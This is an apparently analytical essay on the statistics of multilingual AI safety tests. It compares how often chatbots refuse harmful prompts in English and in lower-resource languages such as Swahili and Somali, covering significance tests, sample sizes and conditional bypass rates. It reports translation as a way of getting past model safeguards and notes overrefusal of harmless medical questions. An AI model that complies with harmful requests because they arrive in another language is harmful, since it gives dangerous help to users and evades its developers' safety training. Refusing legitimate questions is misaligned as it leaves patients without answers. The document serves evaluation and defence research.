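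Aya complied with 17 prompts in English and 4 in Somali. The paper doesn't report how many prompts it complied with in both languages, but p is below 0.01 whatever the overlap. All four models refused significantly less often in Somali, but only two complied significantly more often, and Aya complied significantly less often.

### Kili Technology: a difference of three prompts

Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, tested three models from 2024 with 102 adversarial prompts in English and 102 in French. According to Kili Technology's *GenAI Benchmarks*, reviewers counted a prompt as a success if it produced harmful content, even with a disclaimer. The results are percentages, but multiplying by 102 recovers the counts. (One headline on the page gives Command R+'s English rate as 85.82%. The text below it has 85.29%, which is exactly 87 of 102.)

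| Model | Successes in English | Successes in French | Fisher's p | Difference and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 87 (85.3%) | 84 (82.4%) | 0.7 | 3 points (−7 to +13) |
| GPT-4o | 37 (36.3%) | 22 (21.6%) | 0.03 | 15 points (+2 to +27) |
| Llama 3.2 | 52 (51.0%) | 32 (31.4%) | 0.007 | 20 points (+6 to +32) |

The French prompts are adapted translations of the English ones, so McNemar's test would be more appropriate, but Kili Technology doesn't publish the results for each pair. The totals still limit the possible results. The difference for Command R+ can't be significant, because even in the most favourable case, with three discordant pairs that all go the same way, p would be 0.25. Llama 3.2's difference would be significant however many prompts succeeded in both languages, and GPT-4o's would be significant if at least four did.

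In its companion article *Behind the Scenes*, Kili Technology writes that the differences across all three models "weren't just statistical variations". The counts support this for Llama 3.2, and less firmly for GPT-4o, but not for Command R+. Every model did worse in English, which the article treats as a consistent pattern. But if chance alone decided which language did worse for each model, all three would agree a quarter of the time. The models also received the same prompts, so they are not independent cases.

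Command R+'s result doesn't show that it is equally vulnerable in the two languages either. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −6 to +11 points, so an equivalence test would pass with a margin of 12 points but not with one of 10.

Readers shouldn't judge a difference by whether two intervals overlap. The Wilson intervals for GPT-4o's success rate, 28% to 46% in English and 15% to 31% in French, overlap even though the interval for the difference excludes zero. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* gives the same warning about its own intervals.

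Factors other than language could also explain the significant results. The red-teamers could add up to three turns after each prompt, so if different people worked in English and French, the more persistent group would have succeeded more often. Adapting the prompts to French culture may have made some requests milder.

### HealMed: rare refusals

*HealMed* (2026), a medical test reviewed by physicians in nine languages, reports how often chatbots refused to answer. The questions are harmless, so every refusal is a mistake. Of GPT-4o's 400 answers in each language, none were refusals in English, six were in Swahili (1.5%) and eight were in Zulu (2.0%).

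For Swahili against English, both Fisher's and McNemar's tests give p = 0.03, assuming that the 400 answers are to 400 different questions. For Zulu, both give 0.008. These tiny differences are significant because there were no refusals in English, so the refusal in every discordant pair is in Swahili or Zulu. Swahili has six discordant pairs, the minimum needed for significance, and with one refusal fewer, p would have been 0.06.

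Statistical significance does not measure importance. The 95% interval for the Swahili difference runs from 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Whether refusing a few more medical questions per hundred matters depends on how the refusals affect the patients who ask them. *HealMed* cautions that differences in refusals may come from the companies' policies as well as from the models.

The data can't show whether GPT-4o refuses more often in Zulu than in Swahili. Eight refusals in Zulu against six in Swahili give a Fisher p-value of 0.79, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +2.6 points. If the true rates were 1.5% and 2.0%, a tester would need about 10,800 answers per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

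The newer GPT-5.4 refused none of the 400 questions in English, Swahili or Zulu. The 90% interval for the difference between any two of these languages is −0.7 to +0.7 points, so this test supports equivalence within one point. The pilot's English and French results were just as uniform, but the interval for their difference was ±15 points.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Testers often aim for 80%. For separate prompt sets, *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the usual formula for comparing two proportions. With true rates p₁ and p₂, their average p̄, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number of prompts per language is

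n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The difference appears squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts if the rates stay in the same region. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation. Fisher's test is stricter and needs somewhat more, as the last column shows:

| True rates | Prompts per language, formula | Prompts per language, Fisher's test |
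|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 | about 25 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 | about 107 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | about 219 |
| 45% and 55% | 392 | about 412 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | about 474 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,670 | about 5,070 |

The table applies to refusal rates as well as compliance rates, since distinguishing 80% from 90% takes as many prompts as distinguishing 10% from 20%. The last row matters most for leading chatbots, which rarely comply with plain harmful requests in English. Kaur calculates that a comparison using all 520 AdvBench prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the compliance rate from 1% to 0.5%, even with a one-sided test. The chance is 19% with HarmBench's 400 prompts.

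With fifteen prompts per language, a test can reliably detect only very large gaps. Even if a model always refuses in English, Fisher's test has 80% power only when the model's true refusal rate in the other language is 59% or lower. In the pilot, the observed refusal rates were 100% in English and 93% in Arabic. Detecting a difference between those rates would take well over 100 prompts per language.

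When both languages use the same prompts, the number also depends on the expected share of discordant pairs, ψ. With a true gap of Δ, the approximate number of pairs is

n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − Δ²)]² / Δ²

Suppose the compliance rates are 10% in the first language and 20% in the second. If success in one language is independent of success in the other, 26% of the pairs will be discordant, and the test needs about 200 pairs, the same as without pairing. If every prompt that works in the first language also works in the second, only 10% will be discordant, and about 77 pairs are enough. A small trial run can give a rough estimate of ψ before the tester pays for all the translations.

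### Why significant gaps from small tests are too large

A small test can detect a modest gap only when chance enlarges the observed gap. Significant results from such tests therefore overstate the gap on average, even if every tester works honestly.

Suppose a model always refuses in English and refuses 80% of the time in Swahili, so the true gap is 20 points. A tester uses fifteen separate prompts in each language. Fisher's test needs at least five Swahili non-refusals to reach significance, an observed gap of at least 33 points. This happens in 16% of tests, and the average gap in those tests is 37 points, nearly twice the true value. The gaps in the other 84% of tests average less than the true 20 points.

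The exaggeration misleads readers who see only significant results. If ten people run this test and only those with p < 0.05 publish, every published gap will be at least 33 points. A reader who averages the published gaps will get close to 37, and adding more studies of the same kind won't reveal the error. With 100 prompts per language, nearly every test would be significant, and the average published gap would be close to 20.

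The same thing can happen within one study. A tester who tries several languages or scoring methods and highlights the largest gap will usually overstate it. Greenland and colleagues warn that choosing analyses for their small p-values can produce small p-values even when there is no effect. The pilot reports all its languages, so it doesn't have this problem. But its 53-point Swahili gap is still a rough estimate, with an interval from 22 to 75. Someone planning a larger test should not assume the true gap is 53.

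### More prompts or more answers

Once a tester has a fixed budget, the next decision is how to divide it between new prompts and repeated answers. For a comparison with the same n prompts in both languages and m answers to each prompt in each language, the variance of the measured gap is

variance = D/n + (W₁ + W₂)/(nm)

Each prompt has its own gap between the two languages, and D is the variance of these gaps over the prompts. W₁ and W₂ are the within-prompt variances in the two languages. If a new prompt costs c for writing, translation and checking, and one answer in each language costs a in total, including labelling, the best number of answers per prompt is

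m = √[(c/a) × (W₁ + W₂)/D]

So repeated answers are worth buying when prompts are expensive and answers are cheap, or when the model is inconsistent. Suppose D and W₁ + W₂ are both 0.16, and the tester has $1,000. A pair of answers costs $1 because a native speaker labels them. The table shows the margin of error for the gap when each new prompt costs $10 and when the tester already has plenty of translated prompts:

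| Answers per prompt and language | New prompts cost $10 each | Prompts are free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±12 points (90 prompts) | ±3.5 points (1,000 prompts) |
| 3 | ±10 points (76 prompts) | ±5 points (333 prompts) |
| 10 | ±12 points (50 prompts) | ±8 points (100 prompts) |

Collecting one answer per prompt is clearly best when prompts are free. If translation is the main cost, about three answers per prompt are modestly better.

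Taking the majority of several answers to each prompt also reduces the number of discordant pairs that arise by chance. For Llama 3.1 8B in English, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority of twenty for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three matched it for 95%. If both languages had these error rates, and the model's usual response to every prompt were the same in both, about 14% of pairs would still be discordant with one answer per language, and about 10% with three. These chance differences go in both directions and make a real difference harder to detect.

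Repeated answers to the same prompt can't be treated as separate pairs in McNemar's test. It's better to use one number per prompt, the difference between its refusal rates in the two languages.

### What a significant result leaves open

A biased judge can produce a significant gap on its own. In the earlier example, a judge's errors turned equal compliance rates of 10% into expected rates of 11.3% in English and 21.5% in Swahili. With about 206 prompts per language, the comparison has an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference that doesn't exist. With more prompts, the false finding becomes almost certain, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not the judge's bias.

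Arawjo found in simulations that good agreement between a judge and human labellers lowers this risk for yes-or-no labels but doesn't remove it. The proposed remedy, prediction-powered inference, combines the judge's labels for all answers with human labels for a random subset. In its simplest form, the estimate is

corrected gap = judge's gap on all answers + (human gap − judge's gap) on the hand-labelled subset

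The interval then includes the uncertainty from both parts. To compare languages, the tester needs randomly chosen, hand-labelled answers in each one. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels and gives no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items, so the pilot only just qualifies.

Bad translations can determine whether a small test reaches significance. If three of the eight Swahili prompts that the model didn't refuse had lost their harmful meaning, twelve valid pairs would remain, five of them discordant, and McNemar's exact p-value would rise from 0.008 to 0.06. The Somali result is much more robust. Even if nine of the fifteen prompts were badly translated, the remaining six would still give p = 0.03.

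Both tests also assume that the prompts are independent. If the eight Swahili non-refusals came from four groups of two nearly identical requests each, the evidence would be closer to four discordant pairs than eight, and four would give p = 0.125. Kaur notes that benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, the effective sample size is about half the number of prompts.

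A chatbot may also refuse less often in one language than in another without giving more harmful help, so Zhou and colleagues advise testers to examine unsafe compliance separately when refusals fall.

The p-value applies only to prompts like those in the test, sent to the same model in the same way. Part of the gap in *SomaliBench Eval* could come from the models' familiarity with the public English prompts. Dahir proposes testing this with newly written paraphrases, which would help more than another thousand prompts from the same public sets.

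## Comparing many languages, and what larger studies find

Most multilingual tests compare several languages with English at once, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a chatbot has the same refusal rate in ten languages, and a tester compares nine of them with English at the 5% level. If the nine tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

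The nine comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same English answers. With large samples, this lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to about 27%, but it also makes false alarms cluster. If the English refusal count is unusually high by chance, several other languages will look worse at the same time, and readers may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### Holm's correction

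The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value has to be below 0.01 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it misses more real differences than necessary.

Holm's correction, published in 1979, gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats it and all larger ones as not significant.

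The results in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) show the difference. The researchers sent the same 75 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B in English and five other languages. A small safety model labelled none of the English answers as unsafe, but between five and eight in each of the other languages. Every unsafe answer therefore belongs to a discordant pair, and the exact McNemar test gives these p-values:

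| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | McNemar's p | Holm's limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 8 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| Bengali | 8 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | yes |
| Third language | 7 | 0.016 | 0.017 | yes |
| Fourth language | 7 | 0.016 | 0.025 | yes |
| Tagalog | 5 | 0.063 | 0.050 | no |

Only Swahili and Bengali would have met Bonferroni's limit of 0.01. In the pilot, which has four comparisons with English, the Swahili and Somali gaps both remain significant after Holm's correction, with adjusted p-values of 0.02 and 0.0002 respectively.

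Neither correction helps with systematic errors. The prompts in *A Translational Note* came from a translation program, and a judge with only a billion parameters labelled the answers, so mistakes by either could have produced all the unsafe answers. The paper also compares its rates with the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023, and suggests that safety training has improved since. But the 79% is a best-of-four rate from a different model.

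The tester also has to decide which tests to group into a family. For their study of partly translated prompts, Zhou and colleagues specified a family of six tests for their two main models in advance, and a separate family of three for each model they added later. The smallest p-value had to be below 0.0083 in the family of six and below 0.017 in each family of three. A tester who chooses the family after seeing the p-values can often pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

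### The worst of ten languages

Small tests tend to exaggerate how badly a chatbot does in its worst language. Suppose a chatbot refuses 80% of harmful requests in each of ten languages, and a tester sends fifteen different prompts in each. On average, the lowest refusal rate in the results will be 63% and the highest will be 94%, a gap of 31 points between languages that are equally safe.

If the tester then repeats the test in the worst language with new prompts, the expected score is 80% again, which looks like an improvement. With 100 prompts per language, the worst score would average about 74%, so the larger sample reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

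This complicates a sensible recommendation by Yong and colleagues, who argue in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that researchers should report a model's worst language as well as its average. They recalculated published harmlessness scores from the first generation of chatbots. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69 but scored only 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (86 against 82) but a lower worst score (63 against 70).

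An average can hide a serious failure in one language. But a model's lowest score tends to fall as a tester adds languages, even if the model doesn't change, so lowest scores are comparable only between models tested in the same languages. Llama-2's lowest score in this comparison, 63.5, comes from eight languages, while the other models were tested in ten. One of the two languages missing for Llama-2 is Bengali, in which both ChatGPT and Vicuna had their lowest scores.

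### Partial pooling

Partial pooling reduces this exaggeration by drawing each language's rate towards the average of all the languages. It draws noisy estimates further than precise ones:

pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = T / (T + V/n)

T is the variance of the true rates between languages, V is the variance of single answers, and n is the number of prompts per language. If the true rates differ a lot between languages, T is large, w is close to 1, and the estimate for each language stays close to its observed rate. If chance could explain all the observed differences, w is close to 0.

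Suppose the average refusal rate is 80% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A language with 9 refusals out of 15 has an observed rate of 60%. Here w is 0.48, so the pooled rate is about 70%. With 60 refusals out of 100, w would be 0.86 and the pooled rate 63%.

A tester can estimate T by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed rates. In the pilot, the rates run from 0% to 100%, a far wider spread than chance could produce, so w is about 0.98. Pooling would raise the Somali rate only from 0% to just over 1%.

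The method assumes the tester has no reason to expect any particular language to do better or worse. That is doubtful for English, which developers train on most, so it makes sense to leave English out of the average. Pooling can also hide a real failure in one language by moving its rate toward the others. Testers who publish pooled rates should publish the raw counts next to them.

### A trend through five languages

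Dahir's claim about resources concerns the order of the languages. For *The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes*, he scored each language on an index that combines the amount of text on the web, the number of pieces into which a tokenizer splits its words, and its coverage in multilingual test sets:

| Language | Resource index | Refusals out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.98 | 15 |
| French | +0.62 | 15 |
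| Arabic | −0.18 | 14 |
| Swahili | −0.40 | 7 |
| Somali | −1.02 | 0 |

He reports a Spearman correlation of ρ = 0.97 (p = 0.005). Spearman's ρ compares only ranks and equals 1 when two lists have the same order. Here it is slightly lower because English and French are tied.

The sample size for this correlation is five, the number of languages, rather than 75, the number of answers. The reported p-value matches a common approximation that is unreliable for so few points, but the exact value is easy to calculate. If resources had nothing to do with refusals, all 60 distinct ways of assigning the five counts to the languages would be equally likely (there are 60 because two of the counts are the same). Only two of these give a correlation as strong as the observed one: Dahir's own arrangement and its mirror image, in which refusals rise as resources fall. The exact p-value is therefore 2/60,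 or about 0.03.

With five languages, the exact two-sided p-value can't be below 2/120, or 0.017, even without a tie. The result also depends on the order of Arabic and Swahili, which are close together on the index. Dahir used the tokenizer from OpenAI's models for the index, not Llama's. If a different index had put Swahili above Arabic, ρ would be 0.87 and the exact p-value 0.10.

The trend is still plausible, but other things vary along with resources across these five languages. Only the English prompts weren't translated, and French shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English. Claude's draft translations were probably worse in the languages with less text to learn from. Five languages are too few to tell these explanations apart.

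### A threshold from two points

Dahir goes further and argues that refusals collapse below a threshold. English and French are at the top and Somali is at the bottom, so the shape of the curve between them depends on Arabic and Swahili, which have fifteen prompts each.

A smooth decline can look like a sudden drop because no rate can go above 100% or below 0%. If the log-odds of a refusal fell steadily with the index, following 2.5 + 6 × index, the refusal rates would be almost 100% in English and French, 81% in Arabic, 52% in Swahili and 3% in Somali. Counts like the pilot's would not be surprising under that curve, even though it has no threshold. Telling a smooth decline from a threshold would take several more languages between Arabic and Somali.

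Testing for a threshold would also take more models. In Dahir's follow-up, refusal rates in Somali ranged from 5% to 60% across four models, although Somali's resource index is the same for all of them. If a threshold exists, its position must depend on the model.

Dahir argues that a model fails to recognise harmful intent in a language it handles poorly, and calls this explanation "the only one that makes sense". *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers another. The paper also reports that models refuse harmful prompts less often in lower-resource languages. But even in languages where refusals were rare, the models' internal states often still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, and amplifying that signal restored refusals. In these cases the models seem to have recognised the harm without acting on it. This explanation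 can't account for the nonsensical answers in the pilot, so different models may fail for different reasons.

A second small test found a trend that chance could explain. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent Gemini 2.5 Flash fourteen prompts in each of four West African languages and reported approximate refusal rates of 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna links this order to the amount of training data in each language. But the rates correspond to about 8, 7, 6 and 5 refusals, so each language differs from the next by only one. Fisher's test comparing Yoruba with Igala gives p = 0.45. If all four languages had the same true rate, the highest and lowest counts would differ by nearly four refusals on average, and here they differ by three.

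The refusal rate was about 90% in English, and the drop to Igala is too large to attribute to chance. But the English prompts were blunt questions, such as how to kill someone without being caught, while the others wrapped similar requests in folklore, history or role-play. The study also labelled responses with a keyword rule based on English phrases, which Faruna acknowledges would count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The gap could therefore come from the language, the framing or the labelling.

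### Ten models in 79 languages

A much larger study avoids the shortage of languages but raises a different problem. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Its main measure, the bypass rate, is the share of prompts a model answered safely in English that drew an unsafe answer after translation. The models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

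Ten models and 78 languages give 780 comparisons with English. Separate tests at the 5% level would produce about 39 false alarms if no differences existed, so a list of the worst combinations would mean little. Migone instead looks for patterns across language families, and finds that for most models the risk is concentrated in some families.

That shared pattern may not reflect safety training. The languages with high bypass rates also tended to have degenerate translations, and Migone concedes that the study can't separate the two effects. The differences between models are better evidence because they remained significant after every control in the study. All the models received the same translations, so a bad translation alone can't easily explain why one model did worse than another in a particular language.

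Welo Data (2026) names Migone as a vice president of the company, which sells multilingual training data and belongs to Welocalize, a translation business. In a press release about an earlier study, also with ten models and 79 languages, Welo Data (2025) called weak protection in other languages a "safety liability" for companies that deploy chatbots, which are its potential customers. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, though the paper's warnings about translation and rankings don't help the company sell its products.

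### How a conditional rate creates a gap

Migone's measure is meant to represent an attacker who gets a safe answer in English and tries again in translation. But it can make another language look less safe than English when the two are equally safe.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a random 90% of prompts in English and, independently, a random 90% in Swahili. Every answer that is not a refusal is unsafe. Out of 1,000 prompts, the expected results are

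| | Refused in Swahili | Unsafe in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in English | 810 | 90 |
| Unsafe in English | 90 | 10 |

Of the 900 prompts refused in English, 90 drew an unsafe answer in Swahili, so Swahili's bypass rate is 10%. The same calculation starting from the Swahili refusals would also give English a bypass rate of 10%. The refusal rates are equal, with 90 discordant pairs in each direction for McNemar's test.

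The gap appears because the measure excludes every prompt that failed in English and counts the remaining Swahili failures. Its size depends on how many prompts failed in both languages. If the same 100 prompts failed in both, the bypass rate would be 0%.

To get the missing baseline, the tester rewords each prompt that the model answered safely, sends it again in English and calculates the same rate. Only the excess over this English rate can be due to the other language. Repeating the exact wording is a weaker control, because Zhou and colleagues never saw a safe English answer turn unsafe when they repeated prompts to two models.

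Selection probably doesn't explain all of Migone's results. If unsafe answers in two equally safe languages overlap at least as much as chance would predict, the bypass rate can't exceed the overall unsafe rate. So a 30% bypass rate with no language gap would require the model to give unsafe answers to at least 30% of the English prompts. In Welo Data's earlier study, the English rate for hate and discrimination was below 10%, compared with 40% to 50% in several low-resource languages. Selection could account for only part of a difference that large, although bad translations and labelling errors could account for more.

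Conditional rates also make models hard to rank. Migone calculated the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank although none of their answers changed. This invented example shows one way that can happen. Model B gives safe English answers to 600 of 1,000 prompts, and model A gives safe answers to the same 600 and 350 others:

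| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers in English | 950 | 600 |
| Unsafe in Swahili, out of the model's own safe English answers | 285 (30%) | 150 (25%) |
| Unsafe in Swahili, out of the 600 prompts both models answered safely in English | 90 (15%) | 150 (25%) |

Model A looks worse in the second row because it is safer in English, which leaves more difficult prompts in its denominator. It is clearly better on the prompts that the two models share. Rankings by bypass rate should therefore include the unconditional rates in both languages.

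### The joint government tests

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with human labels, run by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts, of which 251 tested resistance to jailbreaks and the rest covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts were harmless.

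The main results are the share of answers that people labelled acceptable. This differs from a refusal rate because a safe and relevant answer to a harmless prompt also counts as acceptable. Average acceptability was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. The report identifies them only as A and B. Acceptability was usually slightly lower in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it.

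With 699 prompts and a rate near 80%, each figure has a sampling error of about ±3 points, so a gap of 10 points is unlikely to be chance. But each country's annotators judged the answers in their own languages. The report attributes more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may come from differences between annotators. The institutes also did only one run per language.

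The direction of the gap varied. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for model A and 14 points below for model B. Part of each gap comes from comparing English with the best of nine languages. If all ten languages had a true rate of 80% on the 148 privacy prompts and their results were independent, the best of the other nine would still beat English by about 5 points on average. The 14-point gap is harder to explain this way.

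The institutes tested about 150 prompts in Cantonese and found that an answer was as likely to be acceptable only in English as only in Cantonese. A conditional bypass rate would have counted the first group but not the second, and so shown a false gap between the languages.

Differences between models could be larger than differences between languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories. The model judge disagreed with the human annotators on as much as 18.9% of labels in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, which is more than most of the gaps between languages. Without the human labels, readers could not have told whether a gap between languages came from the models' safety or from the judge's scoring.

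The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, cites the exercise in its 2026 guidance brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, as emerging evidence that safety training can degrade outside English. That cautious wording fits the results, since the tests covered two older models and the average gaps were modest.

### Newer commercial models

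As mentioned earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili, one of the most lopsided results. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, published in the proceedings of a 2026 workshop on multilingual language models, reports these figures. Its 4,900 prompt pairs tested for social bias along nine demographic lines. They did not ask for weapons or malware, so a refusal is not necessarily the safer answer.

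If the pairs are independent, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. All 169 discordant pairs go the same way, and the rule of three puts the Swahili refusal rate below 0.06%. The paper concludes that safety mechanisms are "anchored to English-language tokens". That is one possible explanation, but the zero also depends on how the researchers detected refusals, since a rule that looks for English phrases would miss refusals written in Swahili. GPT-5.2 answered more than 96% of the English prompts, so the result is little evidence of how it handles requests that it nearly always refuses in English.

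In the same paper, the rate of stereotypes shifted by up to 12 points between the languages, but not always in the same way for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash or for every demographic group. The 12-point shift was the largest among many comparisons, so repeating that comparison would probably give a smaller one.

GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern on the harmless medical questions in *HealMed*, where 14 of its 16 refusals across nine languages were in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused only two questions in total. So both the kind of prompt and the model version can change which language gets more refusals.

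Zhou and colleagues mixed English with Spanish or Chinese in harmful prompts, and GPT-5.4-mini refused more than 97% of them in every mix. But all three languages are well-resourced, and in *TukaBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate was 38 percentage points lower in African languages than in English.

Developers sometimes give refusal rates by language in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. These rates need the same checks as results from a small test, starting with the number of prompts. For example, it takes thousands of prompts per language to reliably detect the difference between a refusal rate of 99.5% in English and 99% in Hindi.

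### Small open models do not all fail the same way

The gap in Dahir's pilot is extreme, but other researchers have found large gaps in related models. Al Sahili and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the unsafe prompts from XSTest, a set that pairs dangerous requests with similar-looking safe ones. The model refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The drop from English was statistically significant in nine of eleven languages. If there were no real differences, chance would produce an average of about 0.5 significant results across the eleven.

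They ran the same test on Qwen2.5-7B. It refused unsafe prompts at largely similar rates across languages, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed this problem, and a single score for both kinds of prompt would not have distinguished it from Llama's.

Neuwinger and colleagues also found gaps in both directions in larger open models. On one of their prompt sets, translated prompts succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English ones against Olmo, Gemma and two versions of Apertus, but Llama failed most often in English. Some models kept success rates low by refusing too readily. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 32% to 45% of the harmless prompts.

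Whether a language appears more or less safe than English can depend on the model. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models on 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with human labels for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. On its safety-gap score, Yoruba ranged from 0.23 worse than English to 0.35 better, depending on the model. The researchers attribute much of the apparent safety to models failing to understand the prompt.

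### Using earlier results to read a new test

These studies can serve as the starting point for a new estimate. The calculation is the same as in partial pooling, except that it uses earlier gaps in similar models instead of the average over languages.

Suppose a tester gets 15 refusals out of 15 in English and 9 out of 15 in Swahili, a gap of 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 13. If the model is a small open one, and earlier gaps in such models averaged 30 points with a standard deviation of 25, combining those gaps with this result gives an estimate of 38 points. If the model is a recent commercial one, and earlier gaps in such models averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 15, the same counts give an estimate of 25 points.

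These averages are invented, and the published studies differ too much from one another to supply exact ones. The standard deviation matters most. A tester who assumed that gaps in commercial models vary by only 5 points would cut the estimate to about 10, and could dismiss a real failure like the one in Claude Haiku 4.5. When a small test and earlier results disagree this much, running more prompts is better than arguing about the prior.

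Earlier results are a poorer guide to the direction of a gap between languages. English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a tester has no good reason to use a one-sided test that looks only for worse results outside English. Results from one model are also weak evidence about another, even for the same language. A tester who finds a gap in Llama has to test ChatGPT before warning people who use it in Somali.
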